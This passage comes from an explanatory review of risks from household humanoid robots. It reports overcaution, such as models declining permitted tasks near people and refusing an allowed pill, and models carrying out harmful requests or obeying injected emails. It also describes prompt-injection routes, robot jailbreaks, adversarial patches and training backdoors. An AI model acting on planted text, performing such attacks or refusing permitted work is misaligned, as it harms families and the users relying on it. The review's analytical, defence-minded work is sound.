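The repair would depend on where the attack entered, even if the result were the same open door. If a thief had sent the same words from the parent's stolen phone, *B*₀ would be the owner's instructions, and a better login might have helped. If the parcel had carried a pattern that distorted what the model saw, *B*₀ would be the camera, and more reliable vision might have helped. Neither repair would help against a label that the robot has read correctly. To resist that attack, the robot would have to keep track of who wrote the words and what that person is allowed to change.

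Another review, *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses fewer and wider categories. It sorts 96 papers, selected from 290 candidates, into four layers: the model, the robot's own working parts, the outside services that support it, and effects on law and public trust. Like the review by Liu and colleagues, it places each risk where it begins. The two reviews agree on much, but they aren't independent, because Liu and colleagues used *SoK* to find papers.

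### Instructions in messages and on paper

*Prompt injection* is text or speech from an untrusted source that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. The best evidence that it can reach a home comes from attacks on a product already in use, though no robot was involved. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker who was not an AI expert and knew only the victim's email address.

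The researchers sent the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. The program that reads the calendar then passed the title to the central model, which later carried out the instruction through the program that controls devices in the home. The researchers used this method to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. Google had tried to prevent this by not letting one program start another, but the calendar program's output still went back to the central model, which could start all of them.

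They described 14 attack scenarios, including one that streamed live video of the user, and rated how easy each attack was from 0 to 3 on six factors. A typical attack got 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim, 3 for preparation time and 2 for how little the victim had to do. The average is 2.5, and the researchers call anything from 2.4 upwards "very likely", although the label measures how easy an attack is, not how often criminals try it.

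The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts, so the study shows that it could work but not how often it would. Google has since added several defences, including extra confirmation for sensitive actions. The study still matters for the example home because the parent has linked the voice assistant to the humanoid. Before these defences, an invitation could open a window, and in a badly designed system one might also pass a request to the humanoid.

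Printed notes can also carry instructions. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used a robot arm's camera to photograph a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They gave the pictures to three models that handle both images and text, and asked each model to plan where a piece of fruit should go. Every picture included a printed note on the table. Twenty of the notes were written to redirect the fruit, and one was a harmless greeting for comparison.

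The attacker in this experiment had no access to the models. Over 5,670 trials, the hostile notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes written to look like official orders and notes that ruled out the correct basket worked on all three models. The models also had to explain their plans, and in nearly every successful attack the explanation mentioned the note. However, a model could mention the note and still choose the right basket. Each trial ended with a written plan, so the arm never moved.

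*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a higher success rate, over 80%, for printed instructions tested on a real ground vehicle with a camera. The attacker could not query the vehicle's model and did not know what task the user would give it. The attack still worked when the distance, lighting and angle of the text changed, and when motion blurred the picture. The attack used a method for selecting effective wording in advance, which may explain part of the gap between 80% and 27%.

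A test of GPT-6 models gives little reason to think that newer models do better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old by now. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let three GPT-6 models control a simulated robot arm by writing code. The models could also open emails and files. In the injection cases, the user asked for something harmless, but an email, an update notice or a message from the arm's own software contained hostile text. The attacks succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases.

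Those percentages correspond to nine or ten out of eleven cases, so one different result would shift the rate by nine points. Sun and Zhang also counted some attacks as successful before the arm had moved. In one, a false email led the model to change a settings file so that a joint could turn only 40 degrees instead of 320. Counting this as a success was reasonable because the new limit would have hampered the arm in every later task.

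In another of their cases, the attack runs in the opposite direction, from the room into a computer. The computer screen shows a prompt to approve the installation of malicious software, and an email contains a request for the arm to press the Enter key. An AI agent that works only inside the computer would normally need the user's confirmation for this step, but when the arm presses the key, the computer registers a confirmation. A household humanoid could do the same on an unlocked laptop.

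### Requests that get past a refusal

A *jailbreak* is a request worded to make a model do something its training or rules are meant to prevent. People first used jailbreaks to get forbidden text out of chatbots. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to robots in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*.

Their program, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to write requests and send them to the robot's model, a second to score how harmful each answer is, and a third to check whether the robot could run the code in it. The scores go back to the first model, which tries again, up to ten times. The researchers needed the code check because a jailbreak for chatbots often produced commands that the robot did not have.

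They tested three systems, with seven harmful tasks and five attempts at each. Two of the systems were robots, and their tasks included blocking an emergency exit, secretly filming people and colliding with a person.

| System | Attacker's access | Plain request | Asked again with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia, tested on video clips | Full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
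| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | Partial | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog on sale to the public | Requests only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The robot dog is the closest of these to a home product, and the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the dog physically did what they had asked. However, they first got the dog to reveal the instructions Unitree had given its model, then searched for jailbreaks on a computer and read the results aloud to the dog through its app.

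RoboPAIR was hardly necessary, because asking again with fewer details after a refusal worked nearly as well. An attacker therefore needs almost no skill. The result is less worrying than that suggests, though, because some of these "jailbreaks" were requests that any robot would accept. A robot dog that walks forward a metre and sits down does no harm unless the pack on its back contains a bomb, which the dog cannot detect. Robey and colleagues conclude that the harm in a robot's action depends on the situation. A filter that checks only wording will therefore miss many harmful requests.

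*BadRobot* (2024), another early study, found that jailbreaks copied from chatbots often failed on robots. The model might accept the malicious request but then fail to act as the robot's controller. The study's own attacks worked better and needed no access to the model's internals. Liu and colleagues credit the study with drawing attention to a mismatch between a model's words and its actions, and they list tests both in simulation and on a real robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem, in which a model may refuse a request in words and still produce the command that carries it out. A parent who heard the refusal would have no reason to check what the robot was doing.

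Researchers have since attacked other kinds of model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that jailbreak text has been used to make common vision-language-action models perform any movement within their range, and that the effect often lasted well into the task. The survey also describes Shawshank, a test that replaced the malicious request with cues placed in the robot's surroundings and succeeded 2.5 times as often as BadRobot.

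The GPT-6 models did not need a jailbreak. Sun and Zhang asked for harmful things in plain words, and no model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded case. Success rates ranged from 50% to 100% because some attempts failed through clumsiness. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in half of these cases when it did little reasoning before acting and in all of them when it did a lot. Since it never refused at any setting, the extra reasoning improved its competence.

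Only seven or eight of Sun and Zhang's cases were of this kind, and some of the harms, such as profanity and obscene drawings, were much milder than a bomb. The researchers also ran five tasks, once each, on a real arm, which drew a Nazi flag on a whiteboard. None of these runs tested prompt injection. There is therefore direct but limited evidence that current models will carry out offensive requests on real hardware, and the evidence about hostile emails comes from the simulator.

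In the example home, a jailbreak requires someone who can talk to the robot or use its app. That could be a guest, the cleaner, a child or a person who calls through an open window. Most of these people are in the house with the parent's consent, so many household jailbreaks would count as misuse rather than compromise.

### Pictures and objects that mislead the model

A hostile note works because the robot reads it correctly. Researchers can also design an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern that makes a model misread an image and pushes it towards a particular mistake. To a person, the patch may look like decoration or random noise. A model calculates its output from the numbers that represent an image. In a vision-language-action model, that output is a movement. Someone with a copy of the model can work out which small changes to the image will shift the output most.

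Half of the 58 attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues involve cameras or other sensors. Some researchers have made patches that they expect to work on many models, and have tried them in simulation and on real robots. Others have designed textures that cover a whole object. An attack called FreezeVLA makes the robot stop moving, though its designers tested it only in simulation. A robot that stops while holding a full pan over a lit burner, or while helping an old man out of a chair, can do as much harm as one that moves wrongly.

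A patch that only slightly shifts one movement can start the same build-up of small errors that affects any long task. Liu and colleagues therefore think the size of the change to the image is a poor guide to the danger, and prefer to measure how far the robot strays and what state it leaves the room in.

Patches also fail easily, because they have to work from several angles and distances, in morning and evening light, with a cup partly covering them, while the robot moves and its camera adjusts the exposure. Liu and colleagues find that tests in real surroundings remain weaker than digital ones. A burglar who wants the front door open would probably find a printed label easier to make. The patch's one clear advantage for an attacker is that it can pass for an ordinary patterned sticker on a gift box, whereas a parent who finds a strange note addressed to the robot will throw it away.

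### Behaviour planted during training

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, put into a model during training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, an object or something less obvious. Without the trigger, the model works normally, which makes backdoors hard to find.

BadVLA, from 2025, is a backdoor for vision-language-action models. It trains the model with two separate aims, to do its ordinary work well without the trigger and to move wrongly when the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues list tests of it in simulation and on a real robot. Gong and colleagues class BadVLA as a poisoned model file, so the attacker has to tamper with the model before the robot reaches its owner. A vision-language-action model may never write out a plan, so an inspector may have no text that would reveal the backdoor.

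Backdoors in these models don't always work. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks under common conditions, measured how often a backdoor made the robot carry out the attacker's chosen actions. The average was 66.68% with a text trigger and 46.21% with a visual one. Using both gave 58.40%, less than with the text trigger alone. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90% across five models and five real-world tasks. Its trigger is the position of the robot's arm at the start of the task, so no one has to say or show anything.

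*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted by the robotics conference IROS for 2026) describes an attack on robots that use a language model to write their plans. The attack targets a common arrangement in which many robots share one large model on a server, and each type of robot has a small add-on, a set of learned numbers that adapts the model to a field such as kitchen work. The attacker corrupts only the add-on, so inspecting the shared model would not reveal the attack.

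The researchers planted the backdoor by mixing examples containing trigger words into the add-on's training data, usually as one in ten examples. They tried this on seven language models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. The models wrote the complete harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when the request contained a trigger word, and behaved correctly in at least 99.4% of cases when it didn't.

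Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. The researchers ran the poisoned planners on six everyday tasks in a household simulator, such as reading a book and turning on a light. For all five models compared, the poisoned planners succeeded slightly more often on average than the clean ones. An attacker may also want many trigger words, so that no single one attracts attention. When older methods picked the words, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. MuTRAP selects its words by calculation, which reduced that rate to 2.5% or less.

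The high success rates are for written plans. Al Nahian and colleagues also gave one demonstration on a real robot arm, which they asked to serve an apple. When the request included a trigger word, the plan was for the robot to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it adds little to the evidence on success rates.

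The MuTRAP attack requires someone to supply the training data or get into the training process, and someone to add a trigger word to a request later. In a home, the second step might be easier if the robot accepts speech from anyone in the room.

### Do laboratory attacks carry over to homes?

Sceptics have strong objections to most of this evidence. Many of the trials took place in simulators, and several assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model or had tampered with its training. The number of papers shows only that the topic interests researchers. The publicly known hijackings of home robots, those of Ecovacs vacuums in 2024, did not require manipulating a language model.

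One part of this objection concerns what researchers count as success. Liu and colleagues separate two rates:

planning success = plans that serve the attacker's goal ÷ number of tests

execution success = final states of the room that serve the attacker's goal ÷ number of tests

A robot may plan harmful actions much more often than it carries them out, because an object is out of reach, a collision limit stops the arm or the robot lacks the skill. The figures for the notes on the sorting table and for MuTRAP are planning rates. RoboPAIR's result on the robot dog is better evidence because it is an execution rate, although many of the tasks needed only walking and sitting.

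The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three text models and scored the answers in several ways. A program that looked for key words counted 96.0% of jailbreaks in languages with little training text as successful, while another AI model that judged the content counted 2.7%. They did not test robots, and a robot's final movement is less open to interpretation than a paragraph. But the study is a good reason to distrust any success rate reported without a clear account of the scoring.

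Simulators can also understate the damage an attack would do. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports that prompt injection achieved 40% to 90% of the attacker's goal in three simulated tasks, with only five runs for each condition. In one task, the simulator let the robot slice an egg that was already broken. That would be impossible in a real kitchen, so the damage looked smaller than it would have been there.

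The objection about access applies to only some attacks. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes robot jailbreaks as requiring a lot of computation and significant access to the model. That is at least partly true of RoboPAIR's search, but not of the plain rewording that worked on the robot dog 34 times out of 35, or of the calendar invitations, which worked against a finished product.

Some attacks do require a copy of the model or influence over its training, but proponents of this view reply that robot makers share components. Sinha and colleagues point out that makers often build robot models on top of general language and image models and usually can't see all the data used to train them, so a robot can inherit a backdoor even if its maker did nothing careless. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues cite an attack, INFUSE, whose backdoor survives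 when a developer retrains the model for a new use.

If a maker builds on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can get full access by downloading it too, develop attacks on it in private and then try them on the product. Robey and colleagues similarly searched for jailbreaks on a computer and then read them to the robot dog. The attacker's copy need not match the product's model exactly. The researchers did not know for certain which version of GPT the dog used, but RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts whether the search ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

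An attacker could also go through the software around the model. Sun and Zhang note that many robot arms use open-source frameworks, and that an attacker could publish a driver, the program that operates the arm, and advertise it as faster. A hobbyist might install it, but the owner of a finished humanoid would rarely have the chance to. A model is also harder to copy or poison if its maker trains it in-house and keeps the files private. These replies therefore make the laboratory conditions plausible for some products, mainly cheaper ones and those that rely heavily on shared parts, but they don't establish that anyone has yet sold a home robot with a backdoor.

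Liu and colleagues say that their paper counts reflect academic attention, not the probability of an attack. Only 2 of their 58 attacks involve context and memory, the attack surface that covers documents and results from other software. Their rule would also place an attack through a calendar invitation there. Camera attacks make up half the list, partly because researchers can easily measure them. A maker who set priorities by counting papers could spend heavily on resisting patterned stickers and leave the robot's link to the family calendar unprotected.

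### What an attacker needs

Prompt injection through messages needs the least access to a home. The attacker may be in another country and needs an email address or some other way to get text to the assistant. They can send the same message to many people with almost no extra effort. The victim has to do something ordinary, such as asking the assistant about the day's meetings. The attack also depends on what the parent has connected, because it cannot reach a humanoid that never receives text from the assistant, the calendar or the inbox.

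An attacker can use a printed note without an account or network access, but the robot has to see it. Deliveries bring printed text into homes every day, and showing the note through a street-facing window may be enough. Speech works at similar range if the robot responds to any voice, and it could come from a video playing in the living room. These may be the most practical of the new attacks for a thief already outside a particular house, but they don't scale well because each house needs its own visit or parcel.

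Adversarial patches need the same access to the room, and usually technical skill and a copy of a similar model. Backdoors require the most from an attacker, who has to reach the training data, the model file or an add-on long before the robot arrives. Most designs also need someone to present the trigger later. But one poisoned model could go into every robot in a fleet, including those in homes that no attacker has visited or emailed. A hostile message or label is therefore the more immediate concern for a single family, while a maker with 10,000 robots on order has more reason to worry about where its model came from.

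Researchers have tested the parts of the easiest route separately. Nassi and colleagues used an invitation to control a window and a boiler in a real apartment, and Sun and Zhang used an email to control a robot arm in a simulator. Neither team used a message to control a humanoid robot in a home. Whether an attacker could do so depends mostly on how the maker connects the robot to the assistant and which actions the assistant can request.

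## The view that ordinary mistakes are the larger danger

Many roboticists expect home robots to do most of their damage through ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. A robot that cooks, cleans and tidies all day will have plenty of chances to make a mistake, whereas an attack requires someone with a motive and a way to gain access.

Homes are already dangerous places. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a US National Safety Council count of 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, mainly from falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. The count gives an idea of how many hazards a robot would work among, but it is not a forecast of harm from robots, which might prevent some of these accidents, for instance by noticing that a child has a pill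 in his mouth.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when thousands of robots do chores every day. Suppose a humanoid does 20 chores a day and makes a potentially harmful mistake in one chore out of 10,000. One robot would make about 0.73 such mistakes a year, and 10,000 robots would make about 7,300. If an attack did about as much harm as a mistake, criminals would have to break into most of those robots every year to match the total. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows the true rate for a family home.

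### More chores, more hazards

The harm a robot vacuum can do is limited because it performs few tasks. Its maker can list the likely problems, such as stairs, cables and pets, and design for each one. The maker of a humanoid that takes any spoken request can't write such a list, because a user may ask for something nobody at the company thought of.

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of such robots into three groups. *Contextual hazards* depend on the situation as well as on the robot's position and speed. *Misalignment* is behaviour that goes against people's values or wishes even though the user meant well. *Adversarial actors* are people who misuse the robot or compromise it by breaking in. The first two groups are mostly kinds of failure.

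Sinha and colleagues' misalignment group is broad. It includes a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes them, one that makes an offensive gesture, and one that sweeps rubbish under the rug during a cleaning task. It also includes robots that gather resources or avoid human oversight as a means to some other goal. The robot examples are mostly hypothetical, but a family is likely to encounter mistakes like the crushed chips well before it encounters a robot that schemes.

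### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

Roboticists have long defined physical safety as staying out of a set of forbidden states. If *q*ₜ is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time *t*, and *F* is the set of unsafe states, then the robot must satisfy

*q*ₜ ∉ *F* for every time *t*

For example, *F* might contain every state where the robot's arm is close to the child and moving fast. This definition works well for collisions, falls and excessive force, because a computer can calculate them from positions, speeds and forces.

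Suppose a parent asks a humanoid robot to clean the kitchen, and it pours bleach and ammonia into the same bucket, producing a toxic gas. A collision check would not stop the robot, because it has touched nobody, dropped nothing and kept every joint within its limits. Sinha and colleagues use this example to show that an ordinary request carries expectations the user never states.

An allergy causes the same difficulty. Handing a peanut biscuit to an allergic child takes the same movement as handing it to one who isn't. The robot has to identify the child and what is in the biscuit, and take into account what the parent said about peanuts last week. The harm also comes later than in a collision, perhaps minutes after the robot has served the biscuit and moved on to another task.

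Sinha and colleagues call this kind of protection *semantic safety* because it depends on what objects are and mean. Engineers could in principle add such facts to *F*, but no one can list them all, because they include uncut blueberries for a one-year-old, a blanket on a space heater and a great many other combinations. Robots also can't detect some of these facts. A robot without a sense of smell can't tell that milk has gone off, and a dangerously hot glass may look the same as a cold one.

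### Three ways to lose a protection

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley make the fullest case for this view in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. They argue that a robot should meet its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't finish the job, and call this *open-world safety*. For example, a robot that fails to deliver a hot drink can still protect the household by setting it down away from people.

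In a position paper without new experiments, Tsai and colleagues distinguish two requirements, mainly through thought experiments about a robot called Tony. The rules a robot is following must still fit the situation (*protection validity*), and the robot must still be able to obey them (*protection viability*).

**Missed context.** Tony has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Tony plans a path that keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. Its rule about keeping the arm away from glass was correct but did not cover this danger. If Tony can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask.

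Tests on real robots suggest that this is a common weak point. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials in which a four-legged robot worked out safety rules from camera images and kept within the boundaries they implied. The remaining failures occurred because the robot misread the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because it crossed a correctly placed boundary.

**Forgotten history.** Tony wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse it, but another request interrupts. Later, someone asks Tony to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so a camera can't show whether it still holds paint, and the task record may list it as cleaned because Tony started rinsing it. The same lapse could make someone ill if Tony had wiped up after raw chicken and then used the cloth on the child's plate.

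Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on the cloth to last until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean, or until someone with the authority to lift it does so. Robots do not usually store memories this way. A memory system built for getting chores done may delete a fact once it stops being useful for the current chore. Judging how far a job has got is also hard. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newest reasoning model for robots placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time. That is better than the rival models they compared and the 20% or so expected from random guessing, but the model would still often misjudge how thoroughly a cloth had been rinsed.

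Tony makes the same delivery twice, first with an empty container and then with one full of water, and each time a person steps into its path. Its usual sharp stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person when the container is full. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if Tony began it sooner.

This example draws on a test that Tsai and colleagues cite, in which a robot arm carried water. When its software did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software did account for it, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The arm was fixed in place and made a single movement, so the times may not carry over to a humanoid. If they did, a robot walking at 1.4 metres a second and slowing evenly would need about 61 centimetres to stop gently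 instead of 51, and a narrow kitchen might not have room for the extra ten.

These failures can also combine. Tony might notice the lamp cord, leave the lamp alone, get called away to another job and then return with an out-of-date permission to move it. The planner, the safety monitor and the motor controller could all work as designed while relying on the same outdated information about the table.

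### Knowing about a danger and avoiding it

Language models do well on questions about household hazards when the hazards are described in words. Jindal and colleagues built a set of tests, ASIMOV-2.0, based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. They gave models 319 written scenarios and asked, among other things, which of four injuries was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above 90%, averaging 92.3%.

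Scores fell as the tests moved closer to what a robot has to do. When the models had to judge how a proposed action would change the risk, the best scored 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognizing risks in short videos than in written scenarios, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. In another test, models were told their physical limits, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects they could handle safely. The best model pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% of cases. Smaller and faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often can't wait for a large model to respond.

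In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the gap between recognizing a hazard and acting on it. They put hazards, such as a phone in a sink, into simulated kitchens. One copy of a model reported whether the scene contained a hazard. Another copy had to do a chore there, such as washing a butter knife, and deal with the hazard before carrying on.

The strongest of the eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 92.5% of the hazards and dealt with 60.1% of them when it had an accurate written description of the scene. With only the picture, those rates fell to 52.5% and 33.1%. The gap between recognizing hazards and dealing with them varied a lot by hazard type. With the description, the model recognized and dealt with every fire hazard, but it recognized 76.5% of trip hazards and removed only 11.8%. From pictures alone, it recognized half of the food-spoilage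 hazards but dealt with all of them, so a model can do the right thing without identifying the danger.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested that model on only 100 examples because of the cost. They also gave every model a correct record of earlier actions, so an early mistake could not lead to a later one, and they therefore regard their results as a best case.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) points out that an instruction can make sense in words and still violate physical limits on contact and motion. For example, "Carry the soup to the table" is a sensible instruction, but the soup may spill depending on the bowl, the grip and the speed. *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds that a single action can immediately change which dangers a robot faces, and that a simulator which resets after each attempt can't show whether a robot would recover from its own mistakes.

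### The newest models in control of an arm

The models in both of those studies are now old. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones in November 2026 on a set of tasks called RoboRisk, and had them control a robot arm instead of answering questions. It compared RoboRisk with ten earlier benchmarks and studies, including SafeAgentBench, a well-known test from 2024 that runs household plans in a simulator. SafeAgentBench covers harmful requests and unsafe plans but not sudden events, planted instructions or memory. The newest models do not seem to have public SafeAgentBench scores.

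RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks, each run three times. The harm rates without any added protection were:

| What the model had to do | Example | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | Put a phone in water | 11% | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| Find a safer way to do a reasonable job | Move a full cup past a laptop | 32% | 52% | 22% | 71% |
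| React to a sudden change | A cat jumps into the basket | 2% | 9% | 18% | 78% |
| Remember an earlier fact | A pan was heated a moment ago | 0% | 0% | 2% | 38% |
| Ignore a planted instruction | A note says to hand over a knife | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | | 11% | 18% | 9% | 61% |

Zhu and colleagues count likely harm as well as actual harm. Carrying a drink over a laptop counts even if nothing spills, and so does picking up the phone in the first row of the table, even if the model then stops. The rates therefore measure dangerous behaviour, and actual damage would be rarer.

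The second, third and fourth rows roughly match the failures in the Berkeley paper. Missed context was the worst problem for all the models except GPT-6 Luna, which did badly almost everywhere. The other three usually recognized that a phone doesn't belong in water, but they often moved the cup by the direct route because nobody had told them to avoid the laptop.

Memory is probably further from solved than this table suggests, because the model only had to remember something from one or two requests earlier. In the example home, the parent may mention a peanut allergy in March and ask for biscuits in June.

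Zhu and colleagues also ran 13 tasks once each on a real robot arm, with harmless props such as silicone knives and a mannequin. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each did something harmful in two tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in three, GPT-6.1 Sol in five and Grok 4.7 in ten. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both lowered a phone into a bowl of water, and Claude Opus 5.5 also put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy. None of the five models safely completed any of the four tasks that called for a safer way of doing the job.

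Most of the models were too cautious near people. When asked to move a cleaver around the mannequin's hand or pass the mannequin a knife, every model except Grok 4.7 declined without moving the robot arm. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started immediately. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed 30 of 36 similar tasks safely. This caution prevents injuries, but a robot that won't work near people can't do much to help a sick relative.

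The models' caution about medicine varied just as much. In simulated tasks where the parent allowed one pill in a relative's drink, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always refused to add it. Gemini 4 Argon was willing to add it, and in one run it put several pills in the cup.

Google says its robot models are improving. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people, and that it stops a humanoid when someone comes near. Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes it as a test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions, judges correctly whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely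 on the model for safety-critical work, including in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, which would seem to include a kitchen with a lit stove and a four-year-old.

RoboRisk also allows a direct comparison of mistakes and attacks. The three stronger models in the table behaved dangerously in 67 of 189 runs that needed a safer plan, but followed a planted instruction in only 1 of 108 runs. In Sun and Zhang's tests, by contrast, hostile text usually succeeded. The difference is probably due to where the text came from. Zhu and colleagues used notes, labels and a tablet screen in view of the camera, while Sun and Zhang used emails, update notices and messages from the arm's own software. The newest models may have learned to disregard a strange note on the table but not a message that appears to come from their own equipment.

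So the comparison supports the mistakes view only for attacks through the camera. The notes were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording a note until it worked.

### Damage on record and damage alleged

There seems to be no publicly known, confirmed case of a general-purpose humanoid injuring someone in a private home. This is weak evidence of safety because so few of these machines are in homes.

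Laboratory tests have led to minor damage and near misses. In physical trials by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 drove a robot arm into the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit the arm's wrist camera. The researchers dropped GPT-6 Luna from the main physical tests to protect the robot and the people operating it. Clumsy movement caused these accidents, so better knowledge of household chemistry would not have prevented them.

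The most serious claims about a humanoid intended for homes come from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegations that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals in its hurry to bring a robot to market. He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to break a person's skull, according to *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could ...* (Ngo, 2025). He also claims that one robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to the news site Newsio.

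Figure has said that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven. If his claim about the refrigerator is true, the hazard was excessive force, the kind of danger roboticists have studied longest.

### Mistakes scatter, attackers choose

Security researchers reasonably reply to the argument from numbers that most mistakes happen when they can do little harm. A robot that stops too sharply will usually be holding a towel or nothing. If it spends 1% of its working time carrying something hot past the child, about one random fault in 100 would happen during that time, but an attacker watching through the robot's cameras could wait for it.

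This changes the earlier calculation. If only 1% of the 7,300 yearly mistakes happened at such a moment, 73 well-timed attacks would do as much serious harm as a year of mistakes. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. Sinha and colleagues expect determined attackers to search systematically for requests that get past a robot's limits, and a method that works in one home may work in many others.

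Mistakes can also follow patterns. Robots that share a model share its blind spots, so if one pulls a lamp cord and drags a pitcher off a table, others will probably do the same wherever a cord is in the wrong place. Even models from different companies can fail in the same way, as the two that put a phone in water did. However, a maker that learns of such a mistake can correct it, whereas an attacker may find a way around the correction.

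For a family with one of today's robots, mistakes are probably still a more frequent problem than attacks. It is much less certain which does more harm overall, because that depends on how often attackers try and how well they time their attacks, and there is little data on either.

### Causing the same failures on purpose

The dangers from ordinary mistakes and from attacks overlap. Tsai and colleagues write that unfamiliar situations, faulty parts and attacks can each cause any of the failures they describe.

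An attacker can create missed context by changing what the robot sees. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, someone edits a warning sign out of the camera images so that the robot walks into a dangerous area. A malicious guest could create missed context without a computer by looping the lamp cord around the pitcher. False history is also possible, since Azdoufal was able to change the stored memory of an Eiliko companion robot. Someone with similar access to a humanoid might mark a dirty cloth as clean, and someone with only the app could interrupt the rinsing with a new request. An attacker could cause a bad stop by using a picture that freezes the robot, or by pressing stop in the app, while it is carrying boiling water.

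Some protections therefore work against both accidents and attacks. A robot that checks the cord before it lifts the lamp will save the pitcher whether the cord slipped or a guest put it there. But Tsai and colleagues assume that neither a fault nor an attacker can bypass the safety mechanism, and they say that a robot with a compromised mechanism needs a separate security analysis. If a robot runs the check on its main computer, an attacker with root access like that UniPwn gave might be able to turn the check off.

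## The view that people with permission are the main exposure

Some researchers think the person most likely to misuse a home robot is someone who already has access to it, such as an employee of the maker, a contractor, the owner, a partner or a guest. They don't need to steal a password or plant an instruction in a picture. Sinha and colleagues call misuse the most immediate threat from people who mean harm, because makers train these robots to follow almost any request in ordinary language, and every new skill gives a malicious user something else to ask for. They give no figures to support this judgment.

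Cases involving home cameras provide some evidence for this view. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in places like bedrooms and bathrooms until a co-worker noticed. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle the case. In 2021 a technician for the alarm company ADT pleaded guilty to adding his own email address to customers' accounts. Over four years he had opened about 200 accounts, more than 9,600 times in total. The ownership check that would have protected DJI's vacuums would not have stopped him, because the accounts listed him as a user.

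A guest can usually misuse only one robot. An employee with access to a fleet may be able to reach thousands, as a hacker could, and needs to learn less about the system beforehand.

### How a session in Expert Mode works

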